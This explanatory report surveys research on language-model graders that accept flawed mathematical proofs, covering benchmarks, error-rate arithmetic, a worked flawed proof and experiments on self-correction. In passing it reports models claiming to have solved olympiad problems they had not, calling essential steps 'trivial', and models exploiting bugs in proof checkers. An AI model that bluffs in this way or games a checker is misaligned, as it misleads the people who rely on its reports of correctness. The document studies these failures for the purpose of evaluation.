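# Flawed proofs and reasoning steps that language-model graders accept

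## What it means for a grader to accept a flawed proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows why a statement must be true, with each step following from earlier steps or from established results. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs, and researchers also use them to check proofs. A *grader* (also called a verifier, judge or critic) is a model that reads a problem and a proposed proof and returns a verdict, sometimes with a score or a written critique. The *proof writer* is the model or person that produced the proof. A grader can err by rejecting a sound proof or by accepting one that contains a false or unjustified step.

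Model grades are now used for decisions that once required a mathematician to read the proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by their success on 245 university-level proof problems, and a trained grader supplies every score. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that a model makes more attempts during training than experts could audit. If a grader assigns the rewards instead, a flawed proof that it accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. Grades also determine which proofs people read. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used a model grader to filter answers to 700 open problems because the team had too few experts to read them all.

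### Right answers and right proofs

The usual test of a model's mathematics compares its final answer with a known one, which a short program can do. But a model can reach the right answer by a lucky guess, or by relying on a pattern that holds in small cases without proving it. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training look for errors in 3,400 model-written solutions. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set.

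The gap also depends on the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right answers to a set of competition problems about equally often. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%. On the inequality problems in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini scored 71.5% on answers alone and 6.0% when its steps were graded too. These models are now old, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. Still, many mathematical problems, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, have no final answer to compare.

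When models fail to find a proof, their answers seldom indicate this. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. None scored above about 30%, but the models almost always claimed to have solved the problems. One of them, o3-mini, often skipped an essential step by calling it "trivial". A *bluffed proof* has the form of a complete proof, but an essential part is missing, merely asserted or false.

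### Checking by software and checking by reading

Checking a proof written in a formal language is mechanical and doesn't depend on the reader's judgement. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements and each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. If A and "A implies B" both appear, B may come next. Lean is the most popular software among mathematicians for checking such proofs, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant with a large library of verified mathematics, Mathlib.

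Lean's acceptance of a proof has a quite precise meaning. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count a problem as solved only if the submission proves exactly the statement they supplied, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes a fresh run through the kernel, the core of Lean that checks each inference. These checks still fall slightly short of certainty. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) warns that a formal statement may not match the informal one, and that language models have found and exploited bugs in proof checkers. A formal proof is still much more likely to be correct than a long informal one.

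People still grade proofs in ordinary prose because formalizing them is hard. A human author skips obvious steps and builds on centuries of published work, whereas a Lean proof needs every step and starts from the tiny fraction of mathematics that has been formalized, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains. Formalization is quickly getting easier. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, already lists Fermat's Last Theorem among the formalized results, and Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify a paper. But most new AI mathematics is still not formalized. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and only around 45% came with any Lean code, according to the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Three of the papers without Lean code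 have since been retracted because of a sign error.

So somebody has to read the prose, and expert reading is expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the First Proof project, which gives AI systems research problems, needed a pool of thirty referees for 39 submissions. Experts also make mistakes. When two judges graded the same competition proof for Dekoninck and colleagues, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge errs on about 5% of proofs if their mistakes are independent. Model graders are attractive because they are cheap and always available.

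### A flawed proof in five steps

Infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The first few are 5, 13, 17 and 29. Here is an attempt to prove that there are infinitely many.

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and call them $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_r$.
2. Let $N = 4p_1p_2\cdots p_r + 1$. Then $N$ is greater than 1 and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
3. Since $N$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, it has a prime factor $q$ that also leaves remainder 1.
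4. Dividing $N$ by any of the $p_i$ leaves remainder 1, so $q$ is none of them.
5. Hence $q$ is a prime of the required kind that is missing from the list, a contradiction. There are infinitely many such primes.

A *step* is one numbered unit of a solution, usually a sentence or short paragraph, that a grader can judge separately. The *first error* is the earliest step that is wrong or unjustified, which here is step 3.

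To catch the error, a grader has to stop at the word "since" and try to supply the missing reason. $N$ is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3. Two factors with remainder 3 multiply to a number with remainder 1, because $3 \times 3 = 9 = 2 \times 4 + 1$. So $N$ could be a product of only primes with remainder 3. For example, if the list held only the prime 5, then $N$ would be 21, which is $3 \times 7$, and neither factor leaves remainder 1. The grader must then decide whether the error matters. It does, because steps 4 and 5 are about $q$, and the only support for $q$'s existence is step 3.

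The proof is easy to pass because its conclusion is true, four of its five steps are correct, and the flawed step 3 closely resembles a correct step in the standard proof about primes with remainder 3. That proof uses $N = 4p_1\cdots p_r - 1$, which leaves remainder 3. A product of numbers with remainder 1 also has remainder 1, so at least one prime factor of $N$ must leave remainder 3. The flawed proof can be repaired by taking $N = (2p_1\cdots p_r)^2 + 1$ and proving that every prime factor of such a number leaves remainder 1. But the submitted proof contains neither that number nor that argument, so a grader that silently adds them is no longer grading what was submitted.

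A grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it rejected the proof above because of an imagined fault in step 2, a test that checks only the verdict would count that as a success. When Kong and colleagues also required the grader's explanation to match the experts', measured accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points on average.

Researchers use different rules for which errors make a proof fail. Pandit and colleagues fail a whole solution if any step is wrong or rests on an earlier mistake. Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips of notation. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) gives its model grader a looser rule, under which a solution counts as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. Step 3 would make the proof fail under any of these rules, but many smaller gaps would do so only under some, so rates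 measured under different rules are not directly comparable.

Grading setups also vary. Some graders receive a *reference solution*, a known correct proof for comparison, or a *marking scheme*, which lists how many points each part of a proof earns. Many write a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning a model produces before its answer. Developers train a *process reward model* to score each reasoning step rather than write a critique, and a cut-off turns the score into a verdict. In *self-grading*, the model that wrote the proof also judges it.

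### Measuring a grader

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of flawed proofs (or steps) that a grader passes as correct. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct proofs (or steps) that it marks as wrong. If $p$ is the grader's accuracy on correct items and $q$ its accuracy on flawed items, the false rejection rate is $1-p$ and the false acceptance rate is $1-q$. Two summaries combine them:

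$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{p+q}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{balanced F1} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

*Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which stays close to the smaller one. A lenient grader with $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.20$ has a balanced accuracy of 0.575, but its balanced F1 is $0.38/1.15$, or about 0.33, because it passes four flawed proofs out of five. A grader that accepted everything would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy and 0 on balanced F1. Claude Opus 4.8 was also lenient in tests by Kong and colleagues, where it judged 96.4% of valid proofs and 37.9% of invalid ones correctly, for a balanced F1 of 54.4 on a scale of 100.

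Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be very misleading. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that where correct proofs are rare, a grader can score well by rejecting everything. If 5% of proofs are correct, that useless grader is 95% accurate.

The terminology can also mislead, because papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls accepting a wrong solution a false positive. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) calls the same mistake a false negative and uses "false positive" for rejecting a valid proof. From here on, we call passing a flawed proof a false acceptance, whatever term the original paper used.

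All these rates treat human labels as correct, but the labels contain mistakes. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that annotators marked correct and graders rejected. For GPT-5 mini and stronger models, most of these supposed false rejections identified real, critical errors that the annotators had missed, but many of the smaller models' rejections had no basis.

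### Why the share of correct proofs matters

Someone who receives a pile of accepted proofs wants to know how many of them are correct. The grader's two error rates don't settle that by themselves, since the answer also depends on the share $s$ of correct proofs in the original pile:

$$\text{share of passed proofs that are correct} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-s)(1-q)}$$

Suppose 5% of proofs are correct, and a grader passes 95% of those and 30% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader passes on average 47.5 of the 50 correct ones and 285 of the 950 flawed ones. Only about 14% of the 332.5 passed proofs are correct. Nie and colleagues use the inverse of this ratio to measure an expert's workload, which here is seven passed proofs for every correct one.

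The same grader looks much better on easier problems. If half the original proofs were correct, 76% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. On the hard problems, never rejecting a correct proof would raise that share only from 14% to 15%, whereas accepting 10% of flawed proofs instead of 30% would raise it to a third. So when correct proofs are rare, nearly all the possible improvement comes from accepting fewer flawed ones.

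The formula also applies to systems that keep generating solutions until a grader accepts one. Lu and colleagues show that, with unlimited attempts, the expected accuracy of such a system approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct. They measure the benefit of a grader as that share minus the solver's unaided accuracy. In the example, the benefit is about 9 percentage points, but most of the output is still wrong.

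The results were similar for the 700 open problems, which all came from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The grader that Feng and colleagues used passed 212 responses, and the human team could give a definite mark to 200 of them. Of these, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, and 13 correctly answered the intended question. The 68.5% is the share of passed proofs that were flawed. Calculating the false acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed proofs that passed, would also require marks for the 488 responses that the grader did not pass.

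A pass rate is even less informative without human marks to compare it with. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on randomly sampled conjectures. A model check passed between 80 and 85% of the proofs and counterexamples from the first two rounds and all of those from the third. These rates are equally consistent with mostly sound results and with a lenient grader. Expert review could distinguish the two, but it was outside the study's scope.

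## Benchmarks in which people marked every step

To count the errors a grader misses, people first have to find those errors themselves. For PRM800K, an early dataset of such marks from 2023, annotators judged individual steps of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. PRM800K prompted much of the later work on process reward models, but it is a small test for graders. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in the first part of its test set, and every solution in the second part stops at the earliest wrong step. A single model wrote all the solutions. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in December 2024, has 3,400 solutions by twelve models, mostly to harder problems.

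### ProcessBench and the first error

In ProcessBench, a grader receives a problem and a solution with steps numbered from 0. It must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. For the flawed proof about primes above, whose third step was unjustified, the right answer would be 2.

In one of the benchmark's problems, the task is to find the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. Steps 0 and 1 of the solution correctly reduce 568° to 208°. Step 2 then uses the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, whose two sides have opposite signs, to get $\cos(-28^\circ)$. Step 3 correctly changes this to $\cos 28^\circ$, because the cosines of an angle and its negative are equal, but the error in step 2 has already made the solution wrong. The correct answer is 152.

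Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether steps like step 3 are errors, because a step can apply valid rules to a wrong value. So they label only the first error. They count a step as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it leaves out a justification that the solution needs.

The problems come from four public test sets. There are 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two at olympiad level. Open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and the team balanced the numbers with right and wrong final answers. Annotators had the reference solutions, because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated without them. Three experts marked each solution independently. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, and it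 discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions.

At release, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored a balanced F1 of 61.9, averaged over the four sets, and o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.9. Most process reward models did much worse. Math-Shepherd scored 31.5. It was trained on labels that estimate how often a step leads to the right final answer, and on hard problems wrong steps often lead to right answers. A model of the same size that the team trained on PRM800K's human marks scored 56.5.

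These scores can't be converted directly into false acceptance rates, because a grader gets credit on a flawed solution only if it identifies the exact step where the first error occurs. On the Omni-MATH problems, GPT-4o located the first error in 45.2% of flawed solutions. The other 54.8% include solutions it passed as correct and solutions in which it blamed the wrong step, so 54.8% is an upper limit on its false acceptance rate there. GPT-4o also found fault with 34.4% of the correct solutions, so it was not uniformly lenient.

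Open models soon matched most of these scores. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters reached 82.8 without being trained as a grader. By August 2026, Wang, Singh and colleagues had left ProcessBench out of their tests in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) because its solutions are short, and used Hard2Verify instead. They described ProcessBench's two easier sets as effectively saturated.

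### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test graders on the work of much stronger proof writers. They took 80 problems, all made public in July 2024 or later, from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, its shortlists and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. The team removed garbled outputs and solutions with a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, compared with an estimated 10.3% in ProcessBench, so a grader can seldom rely on a memorized final answer.

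The marking took over 500 hours. Each solution went through an initial marking and three rounds of review by a pool of 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. A typical solution took 90 minutes to mark and another 63 to review. Annotators had to check that the assumptions of every cited theorem held, and that any case dismissed with "similarly" really was similar. If a proof left out a case, they marked the conclusion wrong, because there was no faulty text to mark.

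Hard2Verify also marks a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, even if the step's own logic is sound. In the proof about primes, it would mark the third, fourth and fifth steps as wrong, whereas ProcessBench would record only the third. Under this rule, annotators rejected 780 of the 1,860 steps, or 42%. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

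Pandit and colleagues set graders three tasks. In the step task, the grader gives a verdict on each step. For the whole-solution task, the team combines those verdicts and passes a solution only if every step passes. The first-error task is the same as in ProcessBench. The table gives balanced F1 for each task and the share of wrong steps the grader caught in the step task.

| Grader | Steps | Wrong steps caught | Whole solutions | First error |
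|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 78.7% | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 78.6% | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 61.7% | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 43.7% | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 22.1% | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 14.1% | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 10.1% | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Good scores on ProcessBench didn't carry over to the newer and harder proofs in Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. It is hard to say exactly why, because the problems, the proof writers and the kind of question all changed at once. The solutions are also longer. Wang and colleagues measured an average of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 760 in ProcessBench's olympiad sets.

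The errors that graders missed were often gaps in otherwise plausible arguments. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 began a proof by cases and left out a branch. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open grader, accepted both steps and didn't mention the unfounded generalization in the first.

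### Recovering the error rates from the averages

Papers often print only balanced accuracy and balanced F1, but these two numbers are enough to recover the accuracies behind them. Write $A$ for balanced accuracy and $F$ for balanced F1, with $p$ and $q$ again the accuracies on correct and wrong items. Then $p + q = 2A$ and $pq = AF$. Two numbers with a known sum and product are the roots of a quadratic equation:

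$$x^2 - 2Ax + AF = 0, \qquad x = A \pm \sqrt{A(A-F)}$$

On single steps, GPT-4.1 has $A = 56.17$ and $F = 24.66$, so its two accuracies are $56.17 \pm \sqrt{56.17 \times 31.51} \approx 56.17 \pm 42.07$, or 98.24% and 14.10%. GPT-5 has $A = 86.53$ and $F = 85.83$, which gives about 94.3% and 78.7%.

The formula treats $p$ and $q$ alike, so it doesn't show which one is the accuracy on correct steps. Pandit and colleagues observe that weak graders mark nearly every step as correct, so GPT-4.1 must pass 98% of correct steps and catch 14% of wrong ones. If the two figures were swapped, it would reject 86% of correct steps. The detailed results in their appendix confirm which figure is which for both models. On single steps, GPT-4.1 therefore accepts about 86% of wrong ones and GPT-5 about 21%.

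GPT-4.1 passed 670 of the 780 wrong steps. A pass from it is very weak evidence that a step is correct, since 61% of the steps it passes are correct, compared with 58% of all steps in the benchmark. Of the steps GPT-5 passes, 86% are correct.

On whole solutions, GPT-5's averages work out to an accuracy of roughly 94% on flawed solutions and 86% on correct ones, so the higher figure is not always the accuracy on correct items. One flagged step is enough to reject a solution, so a grader that misses a fifth of the wrong steps can still reject nearly every flawed solution. The published percentages correspond to 42 correct solutions and 158 flawed ones. GPT-5 passed 10 of the flawed solutions and rejected 6 of the correct ones, while GPT-4.1 passed 126 of the flawed ones.

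GPT-5 did not always reject flawed solutions for the right reason. Pandit and colleagues also compared the first step each grader marked wrong with the true first error. GPT-5's averages on this measure, 76.72 and 75.66, imply accuracies of 85.7% and 67.7%. The 85.7% must be its accuracy on correct solutions, because it equals the whole-solution figure, and on both measures a grader is right about a correct solution exactly when it flags nothing. So GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but located the first error in only about 107. In the other 41 or so, it either flagged an earlier, sound step or missed the first error and flagged a later step.

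A model can locate an error correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. When Kong and colleagues also checked the explanations, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached a balanced F1 of only 65.1.

The strict rule about later steps also means that one error can count several times in the step scores. The 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, about five each on average, and at least 622 of those steps come after the first error. A grader that finds the first error and follows its consequences gets credit for several steps, while one that misses it can get several steps wrong. The first-error and whole-solution tasks count each solution once, so they probably better indicate how well a grader would filter proofs.

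### Newer graders

The most recent Hard2Verify scores in this report are from August 2026, when Wang and colleagues tested models released that February and March. GPT-5.4 had the highest balanced F1 on single steps (83.9), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5). GPT-5.4 accepted 17% of the wrong steps, Opus 38%, Sonnet 41% and Gemini 44%. Several open models did worse, including Kimi K2.6, which accepted 63%. Models from late 2026 may well do better.

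Gemini's score is lower here than in the 2025 table, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1, probably because the prompt changed and not because Gemini became a worse grader. The original prompt demands a yes or no for every step. Wang and colleagues ask for a list of specific defects and tell the grader to drop vague objections, so a step passes unless the grader names a specific defect in it. The open model gpt-oss-120B, which appears in both studies, scored 74.6 with the original prompt but between 65 and 70 in four runs with the new one. GPT-5.4 fell only from 85.3 to 83.9.

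*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) found a similar problem with small open graders. Prompts tuned for either ProcessBench or Hard2Verify did not work well on the other. A published score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

The cleanest comparison over time, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 with the original prompt, shows no progress (85.8 and 85.3). The benchmark is too small to detect a half-point difference, as the 95% interval around GPT-5.4's 83.9 is about 2.8 points either way. Both models may also be close to the highest score that mistakes in the human labels allow. The scores alone aren't enough to tell this apart from a real lack of improvement.

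### Longer, separate and linked checks

Graders usually catch more errors if they reason for longer. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller gpt-oss-20B went from 59.7 to 70.9, and GPT-5 improved by 12.3% in relative terms. But a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single check.

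Pandit and colleagues explain this by noting that the task is sequential and each step needs its own thought. The later results suggest another reason: repeated checks by the same model catch different errors. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, three runs of gpt-oss-120B each caught between 52% and 55% of the wrong steps, and a majority vote caught 52%. But a rule that rejected any step flagged by at least one run caught 74%, while the share of flagged steps that were actually wrong fell only slightly, from about 85% to 81%. So the model could detect many of these errors some of the time, but majority voting discarded those that only one run flagged.

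Letting the three runs discuss their findings raised detection further, to 79%, and balanced F1 to 82.3. This result is well above that of a single check by Claude Opus 4.6, and checking all 200 solutions cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for Opus.

Another approach is to spend a separate call on each step, with the earlier steps as context. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* tried this on ProcessBench with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model:

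| Method | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| One check of the whole solution | 74.5 |
| Vote over eight such checks | 76.8 |
| A separate check of each step | 79.3 |
| Separate checks, each with a vote | 82.0 |

The second and third methods take about the same amount of compute, because ProcessBench solutions average 7.56 steps. Separate checks seem to help mainly on hard problems. With another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, they raised the score on Omni-MATH from 67.7 to 75.0 but lowered it on grade-school problems from 83.9 to 80.3.

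A version that uses less compute makes a single call and asks the grader for a verdict on every step, then takes the first step marked wrong as the first error. Compared with asking for the first error directly, this raised GPT-5's score on Hard2Verify from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. Some weaker graders did worse: Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6, and GPT-4.1 from 21.3 to 11.9. Pandit and colleagues suspect that closer inspection helps only models that are able to judge the steps.

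Most steps in a solution depend on just a few earlier ones, and the rest of the text may distract the grader. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) therefore had a model list each step's premises, the earlier steps it relies on. The model then checked the step's calculations in isolation and its logic against only those premises. Finally, a program traced the premises and flagged every sound step that rested on a faulty one. GPT-4o's accuracy in classifying steps rose from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH problems and from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K.

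For GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Mukherjee and colleagues also break the gain down by type of step. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 44.9% on steps that only inherit an error, but only from 48.2% to 55.1% on steps with an error of their own. On correct steps it fell from 95.8% to 94.2%. Much of the improvement thus comes from the program following links between steps once the model has found a faulty one. Small models lost more accuracy, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 91.9% to 65.4% on GSM8K solutions with right answers.

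This evidence is also weaker than the evidence from the human-marked benchmarks, because the labels came from OpenAI's o1-preview. The team inspected 71 samples, about a tenth of the data, and found problems with the error labels in 5.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea against Hard2Verify's human marks. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks each module separately, and another call matches the objections to the original steps. In one olympiad solution, an earlier result stated that a set $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma used this result as though it implied that all nonzero elements of $S$ have the same sign, but the set $\{1, -2\}$ meets the first condition and not the second. The grader caught this error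 when the result and the lemma were side by side in a short module.

Across the benchmark, the rewriting mainly reduced false alarms. GPT-5.4 mini caught about 90% of the wrong steps with or without the rewriting, where a step counted as caught if any of eight runs flagged it. With the rewriting, it flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. Barkallah and colleagues also tried grading the original steps one at a time, with and without the full solution as context, but neither variant balanced missed errors and false alarms as well as the full method. When a grader already finds most errors over repeated runs, explicit premises seem to help it more with deciding which objections are sound than with finding more errors.

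### Disputed labels, arbitrary steps and training data

Experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained in ProcessBench, the first three annotators all agreed in 47.8% of cases, compared with 80.1% for correct solutions. Annotators agreed even less on the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding them may have removed particularly challenging problems and that some wrong labels probably remain. ProcessBench therefore can't show how graders handle errors that experts disagree about.

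Hard2Verify's reviewers worked to resolve disagreements, but its annotators could use language models as aids. If models tend to overlook the same gaps, annotators may have marked some steps with those gaps as correct, and a grader that flagged one would lose points.

A grader's score also depends on what annotators count as a fault. In DeltaBench, a collection of long reasoning texts in mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, people marked sections instead of steps. Its scoring counts a section as faulty if annotators marked it as an error or as not useful. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's balanced F1 on this benchmark was 61.8, and annotators had marked only 17% of the sections it flagged. Harder texts may explain part of the drop from 83.9, but a grader that looks for mathematical errors also has no particular reason to flag a correct but useless passage.

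A person or a machine also has to decide where each step begins and ends. Many developers split a solution at every blank line, which Wang and colleagues point out can cut a single derivation in two. ProcessBench's team found the resulting steps so uneven that it had a language model divide the solutions again. In Hard2Verify, the proof writers marked their own steps. These choices affect the scores even when the mathematics stays the same. If someone merged the second and third steps of the proof about primes, a grader that had wrongly blamed the second would get credit for locating the error. If someone split a wrong passage in two, it would count twice in the step task.

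Models may also have seen the problems before. ProcessBench takes its problems from public test sets that developers have used for years, so a grader may compare a solution with a memorized one instead of checking it. Pandit and colleagues chose problems from recent competitions for Hard2Verify to avoid this, and it probably worked for the models of 2025. The protection weakens with each new generation of models, because the latest problems date from July 2025 and the human marks have been public since that October. PRMBench reduces the cost of new marking by planting errors in correct solutions, but proof writers did not make those errors naturally.

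The natural errors in Hard2Verify are also becoming dated, since all three models that wrote the proofs are from 2025. As graders, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught the mistakes of Sonnet 4, the weakest writer, most easily. Graders may therefore miss a larger share of the errors in proofs by today's stronger models than these scores imply.

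## Experiments that separate finding an error from fixing it

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify test whether a grader can find an error, but not whether a model can fix it. In the simplest system that does both, one model writes a solution, looks for mistakes in it and revises. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback struggled to correct their own reasoning and often changed right answers to wrong ones. Some earlier methods had seemed to work, but they used the known answer to decide when to stop revising. A later survey, which *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarizes, found no successful self-correction from prompting alone except on tasks exceptionally suited to it.

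A failed revision could mean that the model missed the error, or that it found the error but couldn't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested each ability separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* and concluded that the main obstacle was finding the error.

### Finding errors in five simple tasks

Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 chains of thought ("traces") that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change hands, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a sequence of open brackets. The team chose tasks where PaLM 2 did badly and mistakes are unambiguous.

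For every task except the brackets, at least three people without special expertise read each of 300 traces and marked the first wrong step. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998, where 1 is complete agreement. For the brackets, the team relied mostly on a program that compares each step with the expected one. Disputed labels, which complicate ProcessBench, therefore probably explain little of a model's poor performance here.

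Tyen and colleagues asked for the first wrong step in three ways:

- The model read the whole trace and replied with a step number, or "No" if it found no mistake.
- The model judged each step in a separate call, with the earlier steps as context, and replied only yes or no.
- The model judged each step separately but wrote out its reasoning before each verdict.

An answer counted only if it was exactly right, as in ProcessBench. GPT-4 did best of the five models. Its average accuracy across the tasks was 39.8% when it judged whole traces, 52.87% when it judged steps separately, and 43.4% when it judged steps separately with written reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2 scored below 25% with every method.

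Written reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on tracking objects from 65% to 91% but lowered it on logical deduction from 68% to 10%. Across models, accuracy on traces without a mistake fell considerably, and Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra call gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. This doesn't explain the collapse on logical deduction, where 294 of the 300 traces contain an error. Tyen and colleagues also scored how well each model's verdicts separate right from wrong final answers. GPT-4 scored 24 on logical deduction, where rejecting every trace would score 78. A score that low is possible only if it accepted at least 80% of the traces with wrong answers, so its main problem on that task was false acceptance.

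### Fixing an error at a known location

Tyen and colleagues tested fixing alone by giving a simple procedure the location of the first error. In one trace, PaLM 2 sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Steps 1 and 2 compare first letters, which leaves "phone" and "ponderosa" tied, and step 3 compares their second letters. Step 4 correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa" but omits "hypochlorite" from the full order, which it gives as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa".

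The procedure keeps steps 1 to 3 and has PaLM 2 rewrite step 4. The original trace used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most likely next word. PaLM 2 makes at most eight new attempts at a temperature of 1, which allows more variety, and the procedure uses one that differs from the old step. PaLM 2 then writes the rest of the trace at temperature 0. The prompt never indicates that anything was wrong.

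In this example, step 5 of the original trace lists all four words in the right order despite the error in step 4. The team scored only final answers, so a perfect repair of step 4 could not raise the score, while a bad one could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The results below therefore separate traces with originally wrong answers from those with right ones. As a control, the team also restarted traces from randomly chosen steps.

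| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

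Whether the procedure helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is the original accuracy, $g$ the share of wrong answers corrected and $l$ the share of right answers lost, the new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-l) + (1-a)g.$$

For tracking objects, $g = 0.439$ and $l = 0.067$. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. Gains and losses balance at an accuracy of $a = g/(g+l)$, which is about 87% here and 68% for word sorting.

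These break-even points are very rough. Every task except the bracket one had only 45 traces with right answers, so the 6.7% loss on tracking objects represents 3 traces. A 95% interval for that loss runs from about 1% to 18%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

### Does this show that finding is the bottleneck?

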